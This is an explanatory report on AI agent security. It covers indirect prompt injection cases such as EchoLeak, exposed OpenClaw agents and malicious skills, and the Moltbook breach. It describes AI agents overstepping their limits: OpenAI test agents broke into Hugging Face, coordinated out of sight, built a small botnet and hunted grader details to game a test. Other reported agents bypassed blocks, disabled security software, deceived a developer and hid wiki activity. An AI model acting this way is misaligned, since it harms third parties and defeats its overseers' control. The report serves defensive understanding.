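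Because the same model handles everything, text from one row of the table can affect how the assistant uses its powers in another. A sentence in a website review, for example, could affect what the assistant does with Priya's email. Three sources of text and three sets of powers make nine possible routes, and a fourth connection that added one of each would make sixteen.

### Why models follow planted text

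The line in the brochure is a prompt injection. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) calls this type indirect because the attacker controls something the agent reads. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions.

A model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and whatever the agent has just read as one long sequence of text. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to put the user's request ahead of text from a web page. But the model has learned to do this only from examples, and no separate mechanism prevents a sentence on a web page from having the same effect as a sentence from the user. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure "instruction boundary collapse" and treats it as the main cause of indirect prompt injection.

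Developers can't simply forbid agents to follow instructions in documents, because users often want them to. Priya might ask her assistant to do whatever a client's email requests. The assistant then has to work out which of the email's instructions she would endorse, and a clever attacker will disguise a malicious instruction as one of those.

In mid-2025, Microsoft Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's email and documents, had a weakness of this type called EchoLeak. An email with planted instructions could make Copilot send out sensitive data without the user doing anything. Chhabra and colleagues cite EchoLeak as a critical threat to a deployed product.

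Chhabra and colleagues also cite a test in which 94.4 percent of agents were vulnerable to prompt injection. That is the share of agents, not of attempts, so it doesn't mean that 94 percent of planted messages will work. The paper doesn't name the models tested, and the percentage would fit a sample of only 18 agents (17 of 18). The test also dates from 2025 or earlier, so it is weak evidence about models that developers have since trained to resist prompt injection.

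Chhabra and colleagues found that attackers who adapted their text to the defence they faced got past eight different defences about half the time. Stopping half of all attempts isn't much protection if the attacker can send another email. If each attempt had an independent 50 percent chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed 97 percent of the time. In practice, attempts that fail for the same reason would not be independent, and somebody might notice the emails.

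Agents can be even less careful with messages from other agents. In the test that produced the 94.4 percent figure, every agent was vulnerable to attacks that exploited its trust in other agents. Suppose Priya's firm has one agent that reads websites and another that pays invoices. The paying agent never sees the supplier's brochure, but it may act on a planted instruction that the reading agent copied from the brochure into a summary. Xu and colleagues judge that research on risks between agents is much less mature than research on protecting a single model.

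### OpenClaw and Moltbook

Several of these weaknesses appeared together in the last week of January 2026. OpenClaw is an open-source agent, previously called Clawdbot and then Moltbot. Axios' *The bot population bomb* explains that people typically run it on their own computers and connect it to a larger model such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek. Developers liked it because they could try out agents outside big technology companies' rules.

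An OpenClaw owner directs the agent through a control panel, and some owners left theirs open to the internet. MITRE (2026) reports that a security researcher found hundreds of these exposed panels on 25 January. The researcher could read the credentials for the applications that each owner had connected, and could take control of the agent's working environment by giving it instructions in its chat window.

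SecurityScorecard, a company that rates other organisations' security, then ran a larger scan and found 40,214 exposed copies of OpenClaw at 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. The number was still rising. An attacker could have taken full control of the host computer in 12,812 cases. Infosecurity Magazine puts the share of vulnerable copies at 63 percent, but SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* puts it at 35.4 percent. Since 12,812 is 32 percent of the total, the lower figure may cover only the most serious weaknesses.

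SecurityScorecard also linked 549 of the exposed copies to earlier breaches. Infosecurity Magazine presents this as a sign that attackers were already exploiting such access, but the evidence is weak because those computers may have been compromised through something other than OpenClaw.

The evidence of abuse is much stronger for OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, which users download from a marketplace named ClawHub. The security company Koi Security audited all 2,857 skills there with the help of an OpenClaw agent and found that 341, or 12 percent, were malicious. The Hacker News (2026) reports that 335 of these belonged to one campaign. They were disguised as useful tools, such as a YouTube video summariser, and their instructions said that users had to install other software first. That software was Atomic Stealer, which steals data from Apple computers. Another security company, Bitdefender,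 found that about 17 percent of the skills it analysed in the first few weeks were malicious.

The campaign used the skills mainly as bait for ordinary malicious software. Unit 42 points out that an installed skill can do harm more directly, by acting through the agent's logged-in accounts and reaching its files and stored passwords, without exploiting a software flaw. A security product that looks for malicious software could miss this, because the program doing the damage is the agent, which its owner installed on purpose.

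Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents, attracted wide public attention in the same week. Its founder said he "didn't write a single line of code" for it and had left the coding to AI. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how the cloud security company's researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found a way into its whole database. The founder had not set up rules limiting what each visitor could read or change.

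The database held 1.5 million tokens that agents used to log in to Moltbook, about 35,000 email addresses, and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Anyone with a token could post and send messages as that agent, but the token alone did not give them control of the agent on its owner's computer. Agents had sent each other working credentials for other services, including OpenAI keys, in plain text in some of the conversations, so Moltbook's mistake also put people's OpenAI accounts at risk.

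Wiz also found that anyone could change any post on the site, and confirmed it by editing one. Thousands of agents read those posts, so an attacker could have put the same instruction in front of all of them at once. That makes this flaw more serious than the leak of email addresses. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* describes the site as an early example of manipulation aimed at agents as well as people.

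Moltbook's count of 1.5 million registered agents made agents seem more widespread than they were. The agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. The site did not limit registrations or check that an "agent" was an AI, so one person with a simple script could have registered a million.

Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook's team closed the last gap just under three hours later, after four rounds of fixes. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same fault independently, so an attacker may have found it too. The creator of OpenClaw responded to the malicious skills by letting users report suspicious ones, according to Secure Blink's *Open Claw Marketplace Flooded with 341 Malicious Skills*. This helps only after someone notices that a skill is malicious. The exposed control panels were the hardest to fix because the 40,214 copies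 of OpenClaw were spread over thousands of addresses, much like the cameras that Mirai infected, whereas Moltbook had one database and one team.

Some of the owners may have been using OpenClaw at work without telling their employers. An employee can install it on a laptop as they would at home and connect it to a work email account. The company's security staff then don't know about an agent that has valid credentials, so they can't revoke its access, check which skills it uses or recognise its actions in their records. A scan from outside can find such an agent only if it is exposed, and can't show whether an employer approved it, so SecurityScorecard's count doesn't measure how common the practice is.

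### Connected software and the Cathedral case

In October 2026, AI agents belonging to the security start-up Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems through ordinary software that Anthropic had bought from other companies. Four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral a few months earlier. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) gives both companies' accounts.

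Cathedral says its agents needed less than 12 hours to find ways in through software for sales, human resources and IT. They reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, as good research practice requires. In its draft report, Cathedral calls the case a warning to all American businesses, because weaknesses in common business software had exposed even one of the most advanced companies.

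Anthropic confirms that Cathedral got into a limited set of systems but says Cathedral did not reach source code, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or customers' conversations with Claude. The company says its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026) adds that Anthropic has no evidence of anyone else using the same flaws.

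The companies also disagree about how hard the intrusion was. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to the business software. Both companies' claims could be true if the 12 hours cover only the successful part. Anthropic also says Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security and did not disclose all of its testing. Both companies had reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells security and had a $1.4 billion valuation to justify, and Anthropic was less than a month from its stock market debut.

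Cathedral's agents were the attackers, and nobody hijacked Claude. Neither company has named the suppliers or the flaws, so it isn't clear whether any of the software contained an AI agent. The case is still relevant to companies that deploy agents, because an agent is another piece of connected software with its own credentials. Alex Stamos, head of security at Cognition, which makes an AI coding agent, told The Washington Post that connecting outside applications to company systems was already a huge problem for everyone.

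The software that connects agents to other systems can also have flaws. Much of it follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the security company Alt Security found dozens of vulnerabilities in programs built around MCP. In controlled experiments, the company's researchers got past security checks in software from Amazon Web Services. Suppliers had fixed the five flaws that Alt Security had made public, but many of the others remained unfixed. The headline is a little unfair to Anthropic, since the flaws were in products that use the standard and the researchers did not report a breach of Anthropic's systems.

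### How much of this is new

Most of these weaknesses existed before agents did. Browser extensions already act inside a user's logged-in sessions, people install them from a marketplace with little checking, and criminals publish malicious ones. The same thing happened on ClawHub within a week or so. Staff used unapproved software long before they had agents, and companies have long given programs more access than they need, so whoever takes over a program gets all of that access.

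SecurityScorecard similarly says that the immediate danger from OpenClaw comes from access and exposed infrastructure rather than from the agents' autonomy. MITRE, however, calls the open control panels "unique" because exposing the agent can allow someone to take it over completely. That seems too strong, since a remote-desktop program without a password has the same effect. An exposed agent is still worse, because it may hold the credentials for a dozen services in one place and an intruder can tell it in plain English what to do with them.

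The idea of tricking a program into misusing its authority is decades old. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler (a program that translates code) that had permission to write to a protected folder. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records. Hardy called the compiler a "confused deputy", and Priya's assistant would be one too.

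Prompt injection differs from these older problems because it has no comparable fix. Technically, it most resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form field, such as the one for a name. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database never treats the name as a command. A language model has no such separate channel because it reads instructions and data in the same way.

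The closest equivalent for humans is the deceptive email, which also works by persuading the reader. An attacker usually gets only a few tries at deceiving a particular employee, but can often get access to the same model an agent uses, test hundreds of wordings in private and send only the one that works. If a thousand companies use that model in a similar scaffold, the same wording may work on many of them. No earlier office software had an employee's access and could also be persuaded by text in this way, and companies have little experience of managing that combination.

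### Single hijackings or agents under common control

The exposed agents raise the question of whether anyone has gathered hijacked agents into something like a botnet. This would require one operator to keep control of agents that belong to different owners and be able to send them new orders, so many separate hijackings would not be enough.

The cases described here fall short of that. EchoLeak could have made an assistant leak data, but it did not give attackers lasting control of the assistant. The ClawHub campaign offered the same malicious software to many people, but it was meant to steal data from their computers, not to direct their agents. Attackers have used hijacked model servers to run agents, but those agents worked for the attackers from the start.

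Moltbook came closest to giving one person a way to command thousands of agents, because its posts could have served as a command-and-control channel while they were open to editing. Wiz changed a single post as a test and does not describe anyone else doing so. An attacker might have had mixed results, because the agents ran on different models and their owners had given them different tools.

Keeping control of an agent is harder than gaining it, because a planted instruction often loses its effect when the task ends, unless the agent saves it. Many agents keep notes between tasks, however, and Chhabra and colleagues describe attacks that corrupt this memory so that the agent continues to act on false information. They also cite research in which planted instructions spread from one agent to another. An attacker who combined these techniques would have something closer to a bot.

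An attacker who found 12,812 computers open to complete takeover could more easily install an ordinary bot program on each one than use the agents. The program would keep working even if the owner deleted OpenClaw. The attacker would have a reason to keep the agents as well only if their owners' email, files and accounts were worth more than the computers' internet connections.

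## Agents that broke into real systems without an attacker

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents in a test of its models' hacking skills, and they were looking for something that would help them pass. Nobody had hijacked them or told them to attack Hugging Face. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call it the first verified public case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved organisation from start to finish on their own.

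### How a hacking test reached Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw that it must use to obtain a secret text called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure everything its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack used a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be very persistent. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

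OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without access to the open internet, but that containment failed. Many agents also tried to deceive the test's scoring.

Many of the agents had no legitimate way to succeed. OpenAI says in its technical report that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks, 22 percent of the test, accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way. When a task was impossible, the research model rarely stopped and instead looked for a way around the rules.

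The agents could have got full marks without attacking Hugging Face. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct flags. But they had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they assumed that the grader would check how they had obtained each flag. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn about this check, which OpenAI's version did not include.

### What 1,200 agents did together

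Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents found each other on an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so probably more than nine in ten never used the board. Most of those that did were drawn into the attack, about 700 by Wijk and colleagues' count. On 11 July, as the attack sped up, over 90 percent of the 533 agents then active on the board joined in.

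Some agents looked for credentials, others looked for flaws, and a few handed out assignments. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Agents asked others to wait while they used a shared resource, and some gave up their own chance of passing to run a risky experiment for the rest. But the coordination was often poor. One agent announced a plan that would go ahead unless another agent objected within about 40 seconds.

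On 10 July an agent found and shared Hugging Face users' credentials that were exposed on the internet. The next day, agents exploited flaws in how Hugging Face processes datasets and began running their own commands on its servers. OpenAI says they went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They ran code on 41 production servers, took credentials for internal services and downloaded four private code repositories.

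The agents also installed a program on hijacked servers to collect orders and send back results, which made those servers bots, unlike the agents' own sandboxes. This botnet had at most 41 machines and lasted about two days, so it was still very far from the internet-wide botnet that Dario Amodei inferred could follow from the incident.

The only customer content the agents opened at Hugging Face was five datasets that seemed to be connected with hacking tests. This comes from the company's own reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. One agent altered a copy of a private code repository and proposed the change, but the change never became part of the company's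 software.

The agents also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reports that they entered accounts on four other services using already exposed credentials. On 13 July, agents also placed a malicious RubyGem, a package of code for the Ruby programming language, in an outside account. It targeted one of OpenAI's internal services, not the programmers who download such packages.

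The attack lost most of its force at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at once. Wijk and colleagues think that an unrelated process shut them down. Hugging Face ended the break-in on 13 July by locking out the remaining agents, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. It had analysed the attack with an open-weight model after commercial models refused the work. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, when agents were attacking its own systems, and connected it to the Hugging Face break-in the next day.

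### What the agents' reasoning shows

The models in the test wrote out their reasoning before acting, so the investigators could look for motives as well as actions. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, covering just over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." A few refused to take part. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system). But these objections rarely stopped the agents for long. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

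The accounts differ on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online, and Hugging Face also inferred that they wanted to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues think information about the grader mattered more. They examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and classified the main interest of about 60 percent as the grader and of about 30 percent as solutions or other agents' attempts.

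This breakdown is rough. The investigators had so much text that they relied on AI agents to read it, using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The investigators found errors in its work and didn't have time to check these classifications closely. They also could not run the main research model. Still, both accounts describe cheating on a test, and neither includes evidence that the attacking agents wanted to harm Hugging Face.

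Without an attacker, it is harder to say who should be held responsible for the break-in. Schneier asks why OpenAI does not face charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and compares the case to the Morris worm, a graduate student's experiment that spread across the early internet in 1988. The comparison is imperfect because hacking charges usually depend on intent, and Robert Morris released his worm on purpose, while OpenAI was trying to contain its agents.

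It is easier to argue that OpenAI was careless. In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alarm led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were communicating and probing the network, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

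### Other confirmed intrusions

Other developers have since found similar cases. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

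In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned, meaning that it departed from what the developer intended. The models had some excuse for the attacks because they had been told their targets were imaginary, but they saw evidence that their surroundings were real, discounted it and carried on recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

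Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported the Meta case in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies. Four leading developers have now had this type of accident, so it is hard to blame one company's engineers or one unusual model.

In one case at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, agents were allowed to use the internet but took unauthorized actions there. Scientific American reports that most of these actions came from an agent built on Mythos 5, and a couple from one built on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*, the Mythos agent tried to plant malicious code in a developer's project and used fake accounts to persuade the developer that the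 code was harmless. It held back from attacking PyPI, a widely used store of Python software. The agent attempted sabotage and deceived a real person, but there was no confirmed break-in.

Unlike these tests, which all involved hacking, an incident in Australia began with a routine research task. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, describes an OpenAI agent that was researching public spending on medicines in June 2026. The agent got past repeated blocks on Australia's Medicare statistics service, opened files that were not public and wrote files to an internal server. Officials know of no personal Medicare information that it reached. The harm was small, but the agent accessed a government system without authorisation.

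### Public pages and borrowed message boards

The largest reported figures count intrusions together with much milder conduct. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by 26 September 2026 OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity". Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reports that four of them were Australian government bodies. A notice means that agents may have accessed an organisation's systems, so the total is not a count of break-ins.

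IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI saying that some models used internet access in unintended ways or lacked ideal restrictions, which could describe quite minor incidents. OpenAI was still reviewing roughly 50 petabytes of data, so it may notify more organisations. It considered the Hugging Face incident the most severe it had found.

OpenAI agents also made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. Two independent researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, discovered the edits in late August. Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May* describes the agents discussing how to complete tasks, get round OpenAI's restrictions and conceal what they were doing. About half of the usernames seemed to refer to OpenAI, and much of the traffic came from a cloud service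 that OpenAI sometimes uses. This evidence was not conclusive, since anybody can choose a username, but OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own, according to Abdullahi's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*.

Other people soon found more sites by searching for the agents' odd names and repeated phrases. By the time Axios published *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), a volunteer group called Swarmchasers had traced likely activity to at least 14 websites. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a Californian non-profit, counted 18 previously undisclosed sites, according to The Express Tribune (2026). These lists probably overlap, so adding them would overstate the total.

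Much of what the agents did there was mundane. Fortune (2026) reports that they made nearly 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki and exchanged over 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. They also requested one Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times, which left somebody's access key for FBI crime data in a publicly readable log.

Anyone may edit a public wiki, and Satter and Seetharaman, who reported the additional sites for Reuters, say this behaviour "falls short of hacking" and is in some ways closer to spam. That seems right, though the owner of DseWiki still had to clean up after the agents. The case also matters because agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had found ways to cooperate on somebody else's website, and outsiders discovered it months later.

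In September, Transluce, a non-profit AI research organisation, and the security company Corridor found incidents in which agents had targeted government websites in the United States, Canada and elsewhere. Sabin (2026), in *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation*, notes that in many cases the agents were using publicly available databases and pages. Some went further, including one that ran into obstacles while looking for Canadian divorce records from the early 1900s and began testing the site for security flaws. Jack Cable, Corridor's co-founder, who co-wrote the findings, called the hacks "quite limited, quite rudimentary" but was concerned that they happened at all.

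Opening a public page, even repeatedly, is not an intrusion. Testing a site for flaws without permission is an attempted intrusion even if it fails, and the Medicare agent succeeded. Using "rogue" for all three in headlines makes break-ins seem more common than the evidence shows and can also make real break-ins seem trivial.

No complete count of these incidents is available. Sabin reports that AI companies and researchers are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models exceeded the bounds of their tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, using a different definition, had documented 44 incidents, including faked results as well as escapes from test environments. Any count also depends heavily on what companies choose to reveal. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune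 (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover events such as the wiki case.

### Irregular's office experiment

The security company Irregular tested whether agents would turn to hacking during ordinary office work. It built a simulated company network, gave agents routine jobs that did not require an attack, and put a security control in the way of each job.

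In one scenario, an agent had to find information in the company's internal documents and broke through the access control that kept it out of some of them. In another, an agent had to download a file that the computer's security software blocked, so it disabled the software. In a third, agents writing social media posts got a password past a filter meant to keep confidential data inside the company.

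The agents in the Hugging Face case were already looking for flaws because their task in ExploitGym was to exploit software. Irregular's experiment isolates how agents behave without such a task. Its agents treated a security control as another technical problem to solve in order to finish their job.

However, Irregular designed the scenarios to see whether this would happen, and three staged examples can't establish how often it does. No real company was at risk. Some of the instructions also encouraged agents to work around obstacles, which makes the results less surprising. Still, an employee given the same instructions would understand that they didn't permit breaking into a colleague's files. Irregular also makes its money from AI security.

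### Bad tests or bad habits

Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, and other critics say the agents did what developers had trained them to do, in badly built test environments. They reject the description of the agents as having gone rogue.

Much of OpenAI's own evidence supports the view that Hugging Face was the victim of an engineering failure, and that the remedy is to build better tests. The company gave agents a hacking task, removed the filters, included tasks that nobody could solve and left the agents running for days. It had trained the main model to persist and to work with other agents. During earlier training, one agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the test to copy the original and received a high score, which reinforced the behaviour. Over one of the training runs that produced the research model,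 agents probed systems outside their task increasingly often.

Some agents have hacked systems while doing mundane tasks, so a hacking test can't explain their behaviour. Nobody asked the agents to hack a Canadian archive or Australia's Medicare statistics. OpenAI's training records contain similar examples. In one, an agent had to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular time. The site had no function for setting the time, so the agent gained full control of the machine and changed the time that way.

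These cases show that agents sometimes break in even when nobody has asked them to hack. They weaken Misra's argument less than they seem to, because he can say that training taught these agents the same habit. Rewarding an agent for getting a result, without checking how it did so, could produce an agent that forces its way into an archive as easily as one that cheats on ExploitGym. Most of the mundane cases also come from training or testing before release, so they are not direct evidence about the agents customers use.

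But if training is the cause, better test environments would solve only part of the problem. A badly built environment explains how agents could reach Hugging Face, why there were so many, and why they had time to organise, but not why they kept going after recognising that the attack was out of bounds. A habit learned in training stays with the model outside the test. OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

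The critics are right that nothing mysterious happened, and that there is no evidence of the rebellion implied by words such as "rogue". But the problem also occurs outside laboratories.

### What follows for ordinary deployments

A company that uses agents for office work is unlikely to reproduce the Hugging Face incident. It won't usually remove a model's safeguards, give thousands of agents impossible hacking tasks or let each agent work on one for days. Most office tasks are short, and OpenAI found that an agent could be more likely to join the attack when its task was harder and it reasoned more.

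Agents often get jobs that they can't complete as instructed, because files go missing, logins expire and websites block automated visitors. Suppose Priya, the office manager at the architecture firm, asks her AI assistant for a supplier's trade prices, which are behind a login she doesn't have. An agent that has learned to treat every refusal as a problem to solve might try a password it found in an old email, where a person would ring the supplier. If the password worked, Priya would get her prices and might never learn that her firm had entered another company's system without permission.

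Production safeguards appear to help. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often models attacked infrastructure outside their task during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI calls related experiments preliminary, and it tested its own product on one type of task, so the reduction might differ in an office.

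Even with a hundredfold reduction, a company that uses agents heavily could still have regular incidents. If agents without the safeguards would go out of bounds in one job in a hundred, the safeguards would cut that to one in 10,000. A company whose agents did 10,000 jobs a day would still have about one incident daily. Nobody has published the actual rate for office work without the safeguards, and it could be far lower than one in a hundred. Most incidents would also be more like the wiki edits than the attack on Hugging Face.

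The agents in OpenAI's tests could do more together than alone, and some abandoned their doubts because another agent told them to proceed. One had hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then treated a "GO" message from another agent as authorisation. A company's office agents can pass on instructions in the same way through a shared folder or project wiki, without an outsider planting anything. Abdullahi also concludes from the DseWiki case that a company can't assume an agent with nominally read-only access will only read.

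## Which defences still work and what agents change

Priya's assistant could get into the supplier's system only because a password in an old email still worked. If the supplier had replaced that password, the assistant could not have got in, and neither could a criminal or a criminal's agent. Most of the break-ins since 2025 relied on similarly familiar weaknesses, which defenders already know how to prevent, as Jack Cable of Corridor told Sabin. But agents do change how soon defenders have to act.

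### What the ordinary measures block

An intruder has to reach a system, get in, move to the machines that matter and do something there. Each of the ordinary defences blocks at least one of these steps.

| Measure | Step it blocks | Why it works | A case it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing exposed services | Reaching the system | Nobody can attack a control panel that they can't connect to | The 40,214 copies of OpenClaw that a scan found online |
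| Patching | Getting in | An attack on a flaw that no longer exists fails, however often the intruder repeats it | exploit_agent, which attacked organisations that had not yet installed available fixes |
| Replacing leaked credentials | Getting in and moving on | The stolen password or key no longer opens anything | The exposed Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI's agents found |
| Limiting access | Moving on and doing damage | A stolen account can do only what the company lets its owner do | The administrator's password that let JADEPUFFER's agent destroy databases |
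| Splitting the network | Moving on | A captured machine can't connect to machines in another part of the network | The experimental worm that copied itself to 62 percent of a test network |

These measures remove opportunities for human attackers and models alike, so they don't depend on recognising the intruder. An agent may then look for another way in, as a persistent person would, so a company needs several of the measures at once.

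Backups can let a victim recover from the last step, though they don't block any of the steps. A UK Government letter to business leaders lists missing backups, outdated software and weak passwords as the simple weaknesses behind most successful attacks. Ransomware groups now target backups too, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of Mandiant's annual report on the intrusions it investigates. Mandiant recommends separating backups from the system that manages the company's ordinary logins, and using storage that nobody can alter afterwards.

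Organisations can be slow to apply remedies they already know. *2026 DBIR AI as catalyst*, a commentary on the telecoms company Verizon's annual study of data breaches, says that it took almost eight months to resolve half of the weak passwords and badly set permissions in the data.

### How long defenders have

When a software maker publishes a fix, it also shows attackers where the flaw was. Security specialists call the time between the fix's release and its installation by customers the patch gap.

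Many software flaws stay unpatched for weeks. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports Verizon's latest figures, which cover more than 13,000 organisations. The median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43. CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers have already used, and organisations completely fixed only 26 percent of these, down from 38 percent a year earlier. A heavier workload may be one reason, since the median organisation had 16 listed flaws to patch, up from 11. Software flaws became the most common way for attackers to get in, accounting for 31 percent of the known entry routes.

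AI probably did not cause this decline. Verizon's data end in October 2025, and Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that this was before the surge in attackers' use of AI to find flaws.

Attackers had also become much faster before agents were widely used. Google measures the average time between the release of a fix and the first known attack on the flaw. It fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024, and Google estimates minus seven days for 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means that, on average, the first known attack came before the fix. The average includes both flaws that attackers discovered before the fix and flaws that they learned about from it. Faster patching helps only with the second type.

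Some criminals break into companies and pass the access to a second group, which then steals data or installs ransomware. The median handover took more than eight hours in 2022 and now takes the 22 seconds in that headline. It is faster because, as Kutscher explains, the first group often installs the second group's tools during the original break-in. The drop is therefore not the work of AI, but it leaves companies less time to contain a minor infection before it becomes serious.

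The best evidence of what AI adds comes from *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), which reports a test by Anthropic's researchers. They gave several Claude models 18 recent security fixes for the Firefox browser and 21 for the core of Windows, and measured how long the models took to produce attacks on unpatched versions. Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, produced eight working attacks for Firefox in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. It also produced eight for Windows, at an average cost of about $2,000.

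Microsoft's automatic service for companies typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90 percent of their devices. Firefox users would have waited 18 days for the release that fixed the flaw the model exploited within an hour.

An attacker with a working exploit still has to find victims, deliver the attack and escape notice, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. The Firefox tests also used only one component of the browser, and the Windows flaws help only someone who already has some access to the machine. But writing the attack used to require scarce specialists. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 Mandiant analysis in which 16 of 25 flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit.

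Real attacks can now come within a day of a flaw's disclosure. Digital Today reports that attackers used a flaw in Langflow 20 hours after it was disclosed, and one in Marimo, another programming tool, after 9 hours and 41 minutes. The reported times don't show whether the attackers used AI.

Companies that patch quickly may have the most to lose from this change. Those that take 43 days were already exposed when attackers needed a month to exploit a new flaw. A company that patches within a week used to finish before most of those attackers were ready, but it would be too late to stop an attack that takes an afternoon to prepare. It can patch faster, though Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes that companies often have to test fixes to avoid crashing their own systems, and that many fixes require downtime.

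One answer is to rush fixes only for the most serious flaws. On 10 June, CISA (2026) issued a binding directive ordering American federal agencies to do this. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* lists four criteria: the affected system faces the internet, an attacker could automate the whole attack, the attack gives control of the system, and somebody is already exploiting the flaw. If a flaw meets all four, the agency must fix it within three days and check whether anyone has broken in. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to meet the new deadlines.

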